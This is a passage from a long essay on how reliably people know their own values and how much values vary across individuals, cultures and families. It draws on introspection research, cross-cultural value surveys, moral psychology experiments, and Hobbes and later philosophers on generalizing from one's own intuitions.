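Asking Paul whether he would turn down a good job abroad helps Anna only if Paul knows the answer. The same is true of questions people ask themselves. The manager can learn about her staff from her own liking for holidays only if she is right about what she likes, which the calculations so far have assumed.

When she consults herself, she may be reporting any of four things:

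- a present feeling (the thought of a week off pleases her)
- a cause of her judgement (she wants the week because she sees too little of her children)
- a stable value (she cares about time with her family, this year and next)
- a ranking (she cares about that time more than about the money)

People tend to state all four with the same confidence, but some are much easier to get wrong than others.

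### Why people think they chose

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which pair was the best quality, and explained why. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

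Some of them may have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admitted. That is less likely to explain the results of another study, in which women read a job applicant's file. Some versions mentioned, for example, that she was attractive or that she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each detail had affected their liking for her. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect them. The women's answers closely matched these guesses (a correlation of 0.89) but not the real effects (a correlation of -0.31). Both groups were almost perfectly accurate about how the details affected judgments of the applicant's intelligence.

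Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions with general theories about what causes such reactions. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

If this is right, people should be careful about generalizing from the reasons they give for their own values. The manager may say she likes holidays because they give her time with her children. If she took this explanation from a common belief about why people like holidays, it is not new evidence about why others like them. Ruth's beliefs about where her love of solitude came from may also be based on common beliefs.

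Critics have replied that mistakes about causes don't show that people are wrong about their attitudes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their current sensations and probably know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. Other critics objected to the statistics in the job-applicant study, and a reanalysis found that the women had some insight into what had influenced them. Wilson said in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

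The critics are right that the shoppers could have known which stockings they preferred while being wrong about why. But rearranging the table would probably have changed many of those preferences, so the shoppers could learn little from them about what they valued in stockings.

### Present feelings

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) went further than Nisbett and Wilson, arguing that people make gross mistakes even about their current experience, and even when they reflect calmly and carefully.

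Many people believe, for example, that they see a large part of their desk clearly at once. To test this, you can fix your eyes on a point ahead, hold a playing card at arm's length just out of view, and slowly move it towards the centre. It has to come very close to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen. This tests eyesight rather than experience, but most people who then pay attention to the edges of their vision decide they were wrong about how clear those edges seemed. Schwitzgebel suspects they were misled because they look straight at whatever they are checking.

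He also describes a seminar at which philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has a distinctive feel, beyond any images and emotions that accompany it. At the end, seventeen said that it does and eight said that it doesn't. If people's minds are built alike, one side was badly wrong about its own experience, even after a week of discussing it.

This argument assumes that people's experiences are broadly alike. Schwitzgebel defends the assumption by pointing out that human feet and livers vary only within limits, but says he would think differently if differences in people's reports matched differences in their physiology or performance. Reports of mental imagery do match such differences, at least in part, so some disagreements about experience probably reflect real differences between people. His case is stronger when people change their minds about their own experience,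 as they do about their vision.

Most of these examples are about the structure of experience, and people can know they are glad without knowing whether joy is in the head or the chest. He concedes that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain. But one of his examples is closer to values. His wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He honestly looks for the anger and can't find it, but he says he is usually wrong in such cases, because she reads his face better than he introspects. This is only an anecdote, and he takes his wife's word for it, though most people can probably remember denying a mood that was obvious to everyone else.

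Russell Hurlburt agrees that people are poor at describing their experience in general terms, but thinks they can learn to describe single moments well. Participants carry his beeper for several days, and an interviewer's questions help them separate what they experienced from what they assume they must have experienced. In 2007 he and Schwitzgebel published a book in which they questioned a woman they called Melanie about the moments she had sampled. At the end, Hurlburt remained optimistic about her accuracy and Schwitzgebel pessimistic. Schwitzgebel allows that training might protect people from error, but in 2008 he saw no robust scientific support for this.

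Hurlburt's method at least avoids one source of error, since nobody has to summarize months of experience from memory. If Ruth carried a beeper for a month, she could find out whether her evenings alone feel as good as she says they do. If she was often bored or lonely, she would have reason to doubt her account of herself. But she might value those evenings for the reading she gets done, whether or not she enjoys every hour, and a sample of her feelings could miss this.

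### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice when someone reversed their moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with twelve statements. About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' personal integrity above their welfare. The others rated current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

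Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered statements with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the statements underneath. The participants' ratings had not changed, so someone who had strongly agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked them to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

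Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, even when Hall and colleagues counted people who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the transcripts and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

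Hall and colleagues left out neutral ratings, so these people had leaned one way or the other, and the reversals they missed moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the scale. People noticed more often when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but even at the ends of the scale they missed 31 per cent of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

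The setting may have encouraged the participants to go along with the changes. The page carried their own marks, and the experimenter described each altered answer as their view before they explained it. We also don't know how long the new opinions would have lasted, because the experimenters revealed the trick at the end.

The results also cast more doubt on people's knowledge of how they rank their values than on their knowledge of which values they hold. Several of the statements involve a conflict between two things most people care about, such as privacy and protection from crime. Someone who values both can find sincere reasons for permitting surveillance or for forbidding it. If she accepts the reversed answer, she probably has no firm ranking of the two, or can't report it, but she may still be right that she values both.

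Other research suggests that people are poor at reporting how they rank the things they value. When Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked people what they wanted in a partner, men tended to stress looks and women earning prospects. These reports did not predict whom people chose at a speed-dating event or whom they dated over the following month.

### Whether a value is stable

To report a stable value, a person has to know that they held it before and will probably still hold it later. Memory is a poor guide to whether they held it before. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along. People who had not changed their minds remembered their earlier opinions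 accurately. So the manager's sense that she has always put her family first is weak evidence that she has.

Thinking harder about the reasons for a preference can make people report it less accurately. Wilson and others asked people to rate how interesting they found some puzzles, then timed how long each person played with each puzzle. The ratings predicted playing time less well if people had first written down why they liked or disliked the puzzles. When people concentrate on their feelings instead of their reasons, their reports tend to match their behaviour better.

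### Judgements that outlast their reasons

Hall's participants easily defended new positions, but people in another well-known study seemed to keep their position after they had run out of reasons. The study, by Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000), used a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged the people who condemned this, mainly by pointing out that nobody had been harmed. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20 per cent of participants said at first that the act was OK, and only 32 per cent said so by the end. Many of the others said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was.

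Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He thought people condemned the siblings because of a moral intuition, a judgement of right or wrong made without conscious reasoning, and looked for reasons afterwards. Stanley et al. (2019) mention similar findings for other taboo acts, such as eating a pet dog.

Royzman and colleagues objected that the participants had reasons that the interviewer had ruled out. They asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable it was that the act would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. The average rating was 20. They then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Twenty-one condemned the act, and none of them changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 could believe that the act would do no harm, and ten had also said incest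 was wrong in itself or broke a rule. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they believed the story was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. By this standard, almost nobody was dumbfounded. But few of the 53 students met both conditions, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

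Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since replicated the effect at lower rates. In their 2017 studies, people admitted having no reason roughly a sixth to a fifth of the time, though the rate depended on the procedure. In 2020 they responded to Royzman's group, arguing that people may endorse a reason on a list even though their judgement never depended on it. Nisbett and Wilson had made much the same point about causes. McHugh's group therefore excluded only people who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it without prompting, and in two of the three studies they also checked whether people applied the reason consistently to other cases. They still found some dumbfounding.

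According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Björklund reported that people were dumbfounded more often when they had to keep something else in mind, though their judgements stayed the same. McHugh's group added evidence for such an effect in 2023. These results suggest that people can judge without first finding a reason, but it might also just be harder to put a reason into words while remembering a string of digits.

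Haidt probably overestimated how many people have no reasons, and Royzman's group was probably too quick to assume that the reasons people endorsed were the ones behind their judgements. The question may also have made reasons harder to give. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded more often when they had to justify their opinion of a harmless but offensive act than when they had to justify their opinion of the person who did it. Some of those who condemned the siblings may have been judging the siblings' character rather than the act.

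Neither side doubts that most participants disapproved, but it is uncertain which value they were expressing. Suppose a woman condemns the siblings and says she does so to protect families from harm. If that is her real reason, she would stop condemning them once convinced that no harm would follow, but she would continue if she believes that incest is wrong in itself. Even if others share her disapproval, she could therefore be wrong about which value they share.

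### The weight of an uncertain report

No study gives a general error rate for reports of values, so any figure is only an illustration. Suppose the manager's report of whether she would rather have the holiday or the money is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever she really prefers. With a = b = 4, her preference would move her estimate to 5/9 or 4/9 if she knew it for certain. If she reports that she prefers the holiday, there is now a 20 per cent chance that she is wrong about herself, so her estimate should be:

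0.8 × 5/9 + 0.2 × 4/9 = 4.8/9, or about 53 per cent

If she reports that she prefers the money, the estimate should be about 47 per cent. The gap between the two estimates falls from 11 points to just under 7, because it is multiplied by 0.6, the probability that her report is right minus the probability that it is wrong. This factor applies when the prior is symmetric (a = b) and she is equally likely to err in either direction. If there is also only an even chance that her staff resemble her, the gap falls to a little over 3 points.

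A report of severe pain is surely more than 80 per cent likely to be right, but a ranking that someone has never had to act on may be less likely than that to be right.

Her staff's reports have the same weakness. If 70 per cent of them really prefer the holiday and their reports are also right 80 per cent of the time, only 62 per cent will say they do. Doubts about introspection are therefore no reason to trust one stranger's report more than one's own, although averaging many reports will even out some of the chance errors.

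Errors that everyone shares won't even out. The calculation assumes that the manager's mistakes are unrelated to her staff's, but people in the same office may all believe that a decent parent would choose the time. Her report would then be a good guide to what they say, and a survey would seem to confirm it, even if many of them would take the money. To find that out, she would have to offer them a real choice between time and money and count how many took each.

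## How much human values vary

If the manager gave her staff a real choice between time and money, her own preference would predict their choices well only if employees weigh the two in much the same way. The calculations so far have mostly used invented figures for this similarity, but psychologists and anthropologists have tried to measure it.

People can have similar values in several ways. They may recognize the same values, so that everyone sees some point in honesty, comfort and loyalty. They may rank those values in the same order. And they may apply them the same way to particular cases, agreeing, for example, on whether honesty requires telling a friend that his novel is bad. Writers often offer evidence for one kind of similarity as if it established the others.

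### An argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that human minds must be very similar because of how evolution works. His argument comes to this:

1. The brain contains complex adaptations, which need many genes working together.
2. Evolution builds these adaptations one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, selection won't favour B much until nearly everyone has A.
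3. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so an adaptation built from uncommon genes would keep falling apart.

Therefore, nearly every member of a sexually reproducing species has all of its complex adaptations.

Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and 10 per cent of the population has each one. Only one individual in a million will have all six, so the genes will bring almost no advantage and won't spread. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein's brain must have had nearly the same design as a village idiot's, and that everyone has the machinery for joy, anger and disgust. He allows one exception, for sex differences where selection pushes males and females in opposite directions.

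Readers found gaps in the argument. One commenter pointed out that gene B can spread when only a fifth of the population has gene A, as long as B does no harm to those without A. Selection for B is then five times weaker, but may still be strong enough. The commenter added that some genes are an advantage only while they are rare, so evolution neither makes them universal nor eliminates them. The same genes can also produce different traits in different environments. These objections make the conclusion less certain, but they don't include an example of a large group of people who lack anger.

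Yudkowsky also says that people in every known culture show the basic emotions with the same facial expressions. That evidence looks weaker now, because Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported in 2016 that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea usually saw a threat in the gasping face that Westerners read as fear.

The larger difficulty is that even if the conclusion is true, we can infer little from it about values. Yudkowsky accepts that one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, although both have wings, and that a single mutation can disable a whole mechanism. Another commenter mentioned face blindness, which may affect about 2 per cent of people and long went unnoticed because they find ways to hide it. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), a reply on the same forum, draws on a contentious book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending to argue that minor adaptations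 can spread quickly and have powerful effects. People also learn many of their values, which the argument about genes doesn't address.

Differences of degree matter for values, because how a person ranks things depends on how much they care about each one. Almost everyone can feel pity, but you can't infer from that whether your neighbour would give up a Saturday to help a stranger move house. Yudkowsky was comparing humans with every possible mind, and by that standard Alexander and his housemate were nearly identical, but they still couldn't agree about noise.

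### Which values people recognize

The evidence that people are alike is strongest for which values they recognize. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted values into ten types, such as security, achievement and benevolence, which covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty to the people one is close to. To check whether the list was complete, he and his colleagues invited researchers in 18 countries to add values that mattered in their own culture. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports that the researchers added up to six each, and that every addition fitted one of the existing types.

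Anthropologists' records support a similar conclusion about moral rules. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases where an account made clear whether people thought the behaviour good or bad, they thought it good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

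That result is remarkable, but the researchers looked only for those seven behaviours, so they could not have discovered a value outside their list. Many societies also had no record of one or more of the seven. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each kind of cooperation. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with small differences between regions. But counting words such as "brave" and "steal" can't show whether people approved of the behaviour.

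The exception from Chuuk doesn't suggest that the islanders had no respect for property, since theft could hardly have shown courage if nobody minded it. They seem to have put bravery above property in that case, so even a list of values that everyone recognizes doesn't show which ones take priority when they conflict.

### How people rank them

Schwartz and Bardi compared how people in 63 nations rank values. People rated each of several dozen values, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), as a guiding principle in their own lives. The main samples were adults in 13 nations. Schwartz and Bardi then checked the results against samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers and 19,000 college students.

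| Type of value | Examples | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | honesty, loyalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | freedom, creativity | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | equality, social justice | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | safety, social order | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | politeness, obedience | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | success, ambition | 6 | 6 | 4 |
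| Hedonism | pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | respect for custom | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | wealth, authority | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The average ratings in each of the 13 nations correlated with those of the other twelve at 0.92 on average, and no nation's correlation was below 0.80. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies teach benevolence early and often because they can't function without cooperation in families and other close groups. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that children aged 7 to 11 in six countries already ranked values much as adults do, though four of the countries were European and the others were the United States and New Zealand.

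Members of the black African samples rated conformity above every other type of value and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. African students' ratings correlated at 0.94 with those from other African nations but at only 0.73 with the worldwide average. A few of these samples gave less reliable answers, but the others showed the same ranking, so the ranking probably isn't just noise.

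Some of the 13 adult samples also covered only part of a nation. The Chinese sample consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African sample of employed white people in one town. The questionnaire asks about abstract values with no context, so people may rate honesty highly because they know they should. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the ratings predict behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation, and that people who like to present themselves well don't consistently favour the values at the top of the list.

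A more serious problem, for anyone generalizing from their own case, is that these are correlations between national averages. Averages can agree closely when individuals don't, because individual differences cancel out. Suppose the ratings of two random people correlate at only 0.1. If we average the ratings of 200 such people, and then of another 200 from the same population, the two sets of averages will correlate at:

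(200 × 0.1)/(1 + 199 × 0.1) = 20/20.9, or about 0.96

Two nations could have nearly identical average values even if people within each had little in common. On Krueger and Clement's personality statements, a random adult's self-validity was 0.32, so we would expect a correlation of about 0.1 (0.32 squared) between two people. The figure for Schwartz's values is probably higher, since few people put power first, but we can't calculate it from the national correlations.

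Research on moral foundations theory suggests that people also mean different things by fairness, much as Anna and Paul did by putting family first. The theory, which Haidt and others developed, holds that moral judgements draw on a small number of separate concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The original questionnaire had a single scale for fairness. In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a revised version, based on answers from 25 populations, which split fairness into equality, the concern that everyone should get the same, and proportionality, the concern that people should get what they have earned. If the manager says bonuses should be fair and her staff all agree, some may expect equal bonuses and others may expect the best workers to get the most.

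Atari and colleagues found that populations differed in their average scores and in how moral concerns related to one another. Their samples were mostly people who answer online surveys, and it is hard to know whether "strongly agree" means the same thing in Arabic as in Japanese.

### How people apply them

In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had been generalizing about human beings from a narrow and unusual group, which they called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). An earlier survey of leading psychology journals had found that 96 per cent of research participants came from Western industrialized countries, which had about 12 per cent of the world's population. Many of these participants were psychology students.

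Henrich and a team of anthropologists got some of their best evidence about values from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, who can accept or refuse the offer. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. American students usually offer 40 to 50 per cent. When the team ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from 26 per cent in one society to 58 per cent in another. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. The researchers suggested that accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

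Most Americans would think it irrational for another American to turn down 60 per cent of the money. But returning favours is one of Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, and the New Guinea players seem to have taken it more seriously than the Americans did. Both groups may have recognized this value, but the New Guinea players may have thought that accepting the money would oblige them to return the favour, while the Americans considered it a windfall.

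Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan claimed that people vary, and that WEIRD people are often at the extreme end of the range, which makes them a particularly poor guide to everyone else. The second claim is harder to establish, because they had to rely on whatever comparisons other researchers had published, and journals are more likely to publish differences between cultures than similarities. But their criticism applies fairly strongly to introspection, since a professor who consults his own values has a sample of one, drawn from much the same group as the several hundred American students in a typical psychologist's sample.

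The largest study of how people apply values to cases is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. Overall, they strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

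The strength of these preferences varied. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. People in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and China, had a weaker preference for saving the young than people in the other two. People in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. On average, though, people in all three clusters preferred to save more lives, so someone with that preference would have been right to assume that the average person abroad shared it.

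Visitors to the website chose to take part, and many were young, educated men. They also had to choose a group, even if they thought the difference between the groups shouldn't matter. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) gave people the option of treating both groups equally, most chose it for comparisons such as men against women. Some preferences in the original study may therefore have been weak, and people would rather not have acted on them. We also don't know how many people would make the same choices in a real accident.

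### What it means for groups to overlap

Studies of differences between countries can make it seem that their people have little in common. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, argued that this comes partly from how psychologists present their results. For example, Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But if you draw the two countries' answers as bell curves, 80 per cent of the area overlaps.

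Hanel and colleagues used answers from 86,272 people to compare 60 countries, two at a time, on 22 measures that included Schwartz's ten values, trust and moral attitudes. The average overlap was 84 per cent. Overlap was by far the lowest for attitudes to matters such as abortion and homosexuality, where Pakistan overlapped by only 6 per cent with the most permissive countries. Men and women overlapped by 97 per cent on average, and people with different levels of education or income by 96 per cent.

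These figures are a good reason not to treat foreigners as a different kind of person, but they do not show that people are alike, because two groups can overlap heavily however much their members disagree. Suppose half the employees in France would take the holiday and half would take the money, and that the same is true in Japan. The two countries would overlap completely, yet a random French employee and a random Japanese one would disagree half the time, as would two random French employees.

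The same figures bear on the reference class problem. If men and women, or people with different levels of education or income, overlap almost completely in their values, Ruth can't generalize much more safely by considering only people who are like her in those respects. Narrowing the group helps only where the groups differ substantially. People born in 1946 or earlier overlapped by just 65 per cent with those born after 1990 in how much they valued excitement, so on that question she should allow for her age.

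### The share that lies between countries

To find out how much people can learn about their compatriots' values from their own, we need to separate differences between countries from differences between individuals in the same country. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, did this with three datasets that measured values in different ways. The largest covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships with others were important everywhere, with high consensus. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share and outsiders don't.

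Hanel and colleagues found that, on average, two countries differed by 0.39 of a standard deviation in their values. If national averages follow a bell curve, this implies that roughly 11 per cent of the variation lies between countries and 89 per cent between individuals within them.

The share between countries matters here because it is also the correlation between two random people from the same country. Suppose you know the world average for some value but nothing about your own country. If s is the share that lies between countries, your best estimate of your country's average is:

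world average + s × (your own answer − world average)

With s at 11 per cent, you should move your estimate about a ninth of the way from the world average towards your own answer. The manager coincidentally gave her own preference the same weight with a = b = 4. In practice you already know a good deal about your compatriots, so your own answer should count for less.

In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) analysed answers to 243 questions from 87,882 people in 59 countries and found that the share differs a great deal from one subject to another. The last column below applies the formula to someone whose answer is 4 points above the world average on a ten-point scale.

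| Subject | Share of variation between countries | How far to move the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 1.2 points |
| Religion | 26% | 1.0 points |
| Migration | 17% | 0.7 points |
| Corruption | 17% | 0.7 points |
| The economy | 13% | 0.5 points |
| Science and technology | 9% | 0.4 points |

Even for sexuality, most of the variation was between people in the same country. A Dutch woman who sees nothing wrong with divorce has some reason to think other Dutch people agree with her, but less reason to think people in general do.

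The share of variation that lies between countries can be small for two different reasons. Palikot and colleagues found small shares both for the importance of family and for the qualities people think children should learn. Nearly everyone in every country says that family is important, so there is little variation of any kind, and someone who cares about their family can safely assume that a stranger does too. But when people choose from a list of qualities such as obedience, imagination and hard work, they disagree within every country. A parent who puts imagination first can't infer much about what other parents would choose, whether they live next door or in Peru.

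These shares also depend on which countries are in the sample. When Palikot and colleagues added more European countries, the pattern across questions changed noticeably (the two sets of results correlated at 0.60). All such studies count careless answers and misread questions as differences between individuals. If half of the 89 per cent of variation found within countries were such error, the true share between countries would be about 20 per cent rather than 11. Compatriots would then be more alike than they seem, but they would still differ far more from one another than their country's average differs from the world's.

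### Differences within a family

Even identical twins who grew up together give different answers to political questions. In 2005, John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing analysed the answers of several thousand pairs of American twins to 28 questions about political issues, such as school prayer and the death penalty. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in answers to an average question, and the upbringing that twins share for 16 per cent. The remaining half or so came from whatever makes identical twins answer differently, including mistakes in answering.

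The estimates depend on the assumption that parents and others treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics. Critics doubt this, and if they are right, the estimated genetic share is too high. But the last figure doesn't depend on that assumption, because it comes directly from how often identical twins disagreed. Opinions on political issues also aren't quite the same as values, although they often involve ranking one value above another.

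Identical twins who grow up together have the same genes, parents and home, and usually the same school. The principle that like causes have like effects applies to them about as well as it can to any two people, yet their answers correlate at only about 0.5. A twin's values are therefore much better evidence of a person's own values than a compatriot's are. But if Ruth had an identical twin, the twin might well take the well-paid job and give up her evenings.

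## Moral philosophy and moral psychology from one person's intuitions

People disagree about what to value, but many moral philosophers have hoped that everyone shares something more basic, which each person can find by looking inward. Thomas Hobbes built a theory of politics on this hope. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), he translated the old saying *nosce teipsum* as "read thyself". He argued that anyone who considers what they do when they reason, hope or fear, and on what grounds, will know the thoughts and passions of everyone else on similar occasions.

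Hobbes limited this claim to the passions themselves, such as desire, fear and hope, which he thought are the same in everyone. He thought the objects of the passions, the things people desire, fear or hope for, vary with each person's constitution and upbringing and are easy to hide. A man can learn from himself what fear is like and what it tends to make people do, but not whether his neighbour is more afraid of poverty or of disgrace. Values are largely a matter of what people want and how much they want it, so on Hobbes's view we can't learn other people's values by examining ourselves.

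Hobbes didn't think that watching people was enough to understand them. He wrote that judging others by their actions without comparing them with our own is "to decypher without a key". But he also saw that the comparison goes wrong, because a person judging others will trust them too much or too little depending on whether he "is himself a good or evil man". Psychologists call this social projection, and they first measured it nearly three centuries later.

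Hobbes's only proof of his account of human nature was to ask each reader to check whether he found the same in himself. If thousands of readers had checked and agreed, Hobbes would have had a large sample, but he would seldom have heard from those who found something different. Readers told what to look for may also be too ready to find it.

### Is everyone selfish?

Psychological egoism is the theory that people ultimately want only their own good and help others only as a means to it. Many readers have attributed it to Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* that the object of every man's voluntary acts is some good to himself. Scholars disagree about how strictly he meant this. His friend John Aubrey recorded that Hobbes once gave sixpence to a poor old man in the Strand. When a clergyman asked whether he would have done so without Christ's command, Hobbes said yes, because the man's misery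 pained him, and relieving the man eased his own pain too.

Even if Hobbes was right about his own motive, his distinction doesn't let him conclude that other people give for the same reason. Pity is a passion, but the claim that people ultimately want to relieve their own discomfort, rather than the beggar's, is about the object of a desire, and Hobbes said we can't learn the objects of other people's desires from ourselves.

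An egoist might answer that people differ only in the particular things they pursue, such as money or fame, and that everyone ultimately wants their own satisfaction. Joseph Butler gave the classic reply in his sermons of 1726. Getting what I want satisfies my desire, but it doesn't follow that my own satisfaction was what I wanted. If the egoist means only that people act on their own desires, the theory is true of everyone, whether or not they are selfish. If he means that everyone ultimately wants the same thing, he needs evidence from people other than himself.

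A single ultimately unselfish motive would refute psychological egoism, the theory that all motives are ultimately selfish, but a thousand of one person's selfish motives would not establish it. However, people are poor judges of their own motives. A woman who feels sure that she helped a friend purely for the friend's sake may have overlooked a wish to be thanked, and a cynic who finds vanity behind all his good deeds may only be applying his theory to himself.

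Experiments can do better than either of them. In 1981, Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 women watch a student called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Some could leave after watching two rounds, while others would have to watch all ten. If people help only to stop their own distress, as Hobbes said he did, most of those who can easily leave should do so. This was true of the women who had read that Elaine's values and interests were unlike their own. Only 18 per cent of those who could leave early offered to take her place. Among the women who could leave early but had read that she was like them, and who presumably felt more for her, 91 per cent offered.

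An egoist can still say that these women wanted to avoid feeling guilty later. Batson and others spent years testing such explanations, and their results count against several but haven't ended the argument. Unlike further introspection, though, each new experiment could have turned out differently.

### From "I judge" to "we judge"

Philosophers still ask readers to check claims against their own intuitions. A passage in Stich describes the method of cases, in which a philosopher presents a situation, gives a verdict on it, and invites the audience to judge it for themselves. In *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, Pust (2001) writes that intuitions are the primary evidence in the analysis of right and wrong action, and of much else. He adds that a counterexample has force only because someone's intuition conflicts with the theory.

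One well-known case concerns a magistrate who can stop a mob from killing several people only by having an innocent man executed. A theory that tells us always to bring about the best outcome seems to require the execution. The argument against that theory often goes like this:

1. I judge that the execution would be wrong.
2. We judge that the execution would be wrong.
3. A moral theory should fit what we judge.

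Therefore, we have reason to reject a theory that requires the execution.

Premise 2 is a claim about how many people share a judgement. The philosopher often has little evidence for it besides premise 1 and the agreement of colleagues, and a reader who agrees with the verdict is unlikely to notice that "I" has become "we". It is also unclear who "we" are. If "we" means only the people at a seminar, the premise may well be true, but those people are a highly selected group. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, suspected that philosophy courses either teach students to have the standard intuitions or drive away those who don't.

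The step from "I" to "we" matters most when the conclusion is about what people value. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. He thought we would refuse to plug in, and that this shows something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. Perhaps people just prefer the life they already know, in which case neither version reveals much about how they value reality.

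### Evidence about morality or about people

Many philosophers would say they don't need premise 2, because an intuition about the magistrate is evidence about whether the execution is wrong, not about what people think. Similarly, an astronomer who sees a comet can report it without first asking how many others have seen it.

This reply answers one objection to the argument, but the philosopher now has to explain why her intuitions are a reliable guide to right and wrong. The philosopher Alvin Goldman came to treat a person's intuitions about knowledge as evidence of how that person thinks. Pust pointed out, in a comment that Weinberg and colleagues reproduce, that this makes the evidence more secure by changing the question. We can trust a person's intuitions to reveal something about that person's mind, but philosophers had wanted to know what makes a belief justified.

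The reply also makes disagreement matter more. If a philosopher only wants to describe her own moral outlook, she can ignore a stranger who judges the magistrate differently. But if her judgement is meant to detect a moral fact, the stranger's judgement is also evidence about that fact. Suppose that each person is 70 per cent likely to judge such a case correctly, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that she began with no opinion. Her own judgement makes it 70 per cent likely that the execution is wrong. One contrary judgement lowers this to 50 per cent, and a second lowers it to 30. As with estimates of what other people want, her own answer counts for no more than anyone else's unless she has reason to think she is the better judge.

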